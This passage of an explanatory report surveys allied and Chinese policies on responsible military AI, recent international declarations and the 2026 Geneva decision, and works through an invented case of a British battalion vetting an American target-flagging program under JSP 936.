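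The Pentagon's responsible-AI team also helped to write a NATO version of the RAI Toolkit. Matthew Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said the two sides adapted the American version to fit NATO's principles and data life cycle, according to Breaking Defense. NATO has not published its version, so outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps the American gates, makes any of them compulsory or adds questions about sharing systems between members. Johnson saw the toolkit partly as a way to spread American values on AI, in contrast to China's.

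The Australian Department of Defence updated its position in March 2026 with *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which commits it to a risk-based approach that complies with domestic and international law and "preserves individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". The wording covers outcomes as well as decisions, so an officer could not escape responsibility by showing that the software made the final choice. But this only works if it is clear in advance who is accountable on each project. Australia's cyber agency also issued advice with allies on the security of AI agents in May 2026.

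Canada's defence AI strategy is more general. The Government of Canada wants AI to improve intelligence and targeting as well as office work, and says the forces must first set up guardrails to make it "safe, ethical, inclusive, legal, and trusted". Because these are aims, an engineer would need a directive like JSP 936, or a contract, to learn what to test and who could reject the result.

### What can outsiders see of China?

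China has mostly published diplomatic positions. In a paper submitted to the UN's conventional weapons convention in December 2021, it urged states to keep AI weapons under human control and make the technology more secure and controllable. It endorsed the outcome of the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023, but not the outcomes of the 2024 or 2026 summits.

No Chinese counterpart to JSP 936 or audit of Chinese projects appears to be public. Researchers can study procurement notices, technical papers and the equipment on show at parades, which may show what the forces are trying to buy, but not whether a Chinese officer can reject a system that failed its tests, or what happens to one who does. This evidence is too thin to show whether China follows its stated positions. American officials who cite Chinese speed to justify fewer checks are relying partly on a guess.

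### Declarations and the Geneva decision

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than fifty governments had endorsed by the end of 2024. Much of it repeats the Pentagon's own principles. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this bias as a core problem in international discussions. The declaration is not legally binding, but a country without its own framework can use it as an outline for one.

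The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. More than 50 countries endorsed the outcome in 2023 and more than 60 in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including Britain, Australia, Canada and France. The declaration was the first REAIM outcome that neither the United States nor China supported.

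The 20 principles in the Spanish document are modest. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Signatories also encourage one another to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Such sharing could help allies directly, but the United States, whose systems many of them use, has not signed.

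In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The result disappointed most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. More than 100 states wanted a new law, but all 128 parties must agree, so they settled on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may create no legal obligations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

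The decision changes nothing yet for projects under JSP 936 or the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Since the United States and Russia can each block the text, it will probably require little of them beyond what they already accept. It could still matter for countries without national rules on autonomous weapons, and it would give allies a common vocabulary.

### A British unit with an American targeting aid

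Allies already share software, data and people. On 22 September 2026, Britain and the United States announced a partnership on AI and autonomy meant to help their forces work together more easily. Suppose a British battalion joins an American-led force in northern Europe, and the Americans offer it a program that flags military vehicles in drone video and ranks them as possible targets. The example uses real rules, but the battalion, the program and its error rates are invented.

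The program has an American authority to operate, and its developers worked through the RAI Toolkit, but neither is enough in Britain. Under JSP 936, the Army's senior officer for responsible AI, acting through local delegates, must be satisfied that a foreign system and its data meet British policy, and must have a statement of ethical assurance. The Americans can share a summary of their tests, but the detailed results are classified and the vendor treats its training data as a trade secret. JSP 936 allows "alternative strategies" when full visibility is impossible, so the British decide to run their own tests.

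According to the American summary, the program finds 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. On the desert range where the Americans tested it, 100 of the 200 vehicles that passed each day were military. The program flagged 95 of those and 2 civilian ones, so 98 percent of its flags were right. In the battalion's area, 1,000 vehicles pass each day and only 20 are military. Even if the error rates stay the same in forests and snow, the program will flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so about half its flags will be wrong. A British commander who read only the headline figure would badly overestimate how reliable the flags are, even though the Americans tested the program honestly.

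The British require an analyst to use another source to confirm every flag before anyone treats it as a target. They rate the risk that remains with that safeguard as major, so a defence-wide body makes the decision. Testing and approval take ten weeks.

Meanwhile the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. If the vendor issues a version at the start of every month, the British will approve January's version in the middle of March, when the Americans are already using March's. The two headquarters may then produce different lists of targets from the same video. The battalion could break its own rules by adopting each version immediately, or keep the old one and hope that the vendor keeps supporting it. Washington could also ban the model that the program runs on, as it banned Claude in 2026, for reasons unrelated to the program's quality. The British would then have to test a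 replacement at short notice. Cole and Wilkinson report that British policymakers already worry about an American "kill switch".

The rules are looser for sharing in the other direction, such as giving the vendor the battalion's drone video to help improve the program in snow. When Britain exports AI or data, the senior officer "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that the partner will use it in line with British policy, whereas the wording for imports is "must". Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification, so Britain might consider a program improved with its secret video too secret to give to a third ally in the same force.

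The battalion could not avoid these duties by leaving the software with the Americans and accepting only a list of coordinates, because the ministry counts AI outputs shared by allies as AI. The British officer may not know that the duties apply, since a grid reference from a program looks the same as one from a scout. JSP 936 requires British staff to label anything they produce with AI, but it cannot require an American headquarters to do so. The allies could solve the labelling problem with little effort by agreeing to mark each target with the program and version that proposed it, the age of the imagery and the name of whoever checked it.
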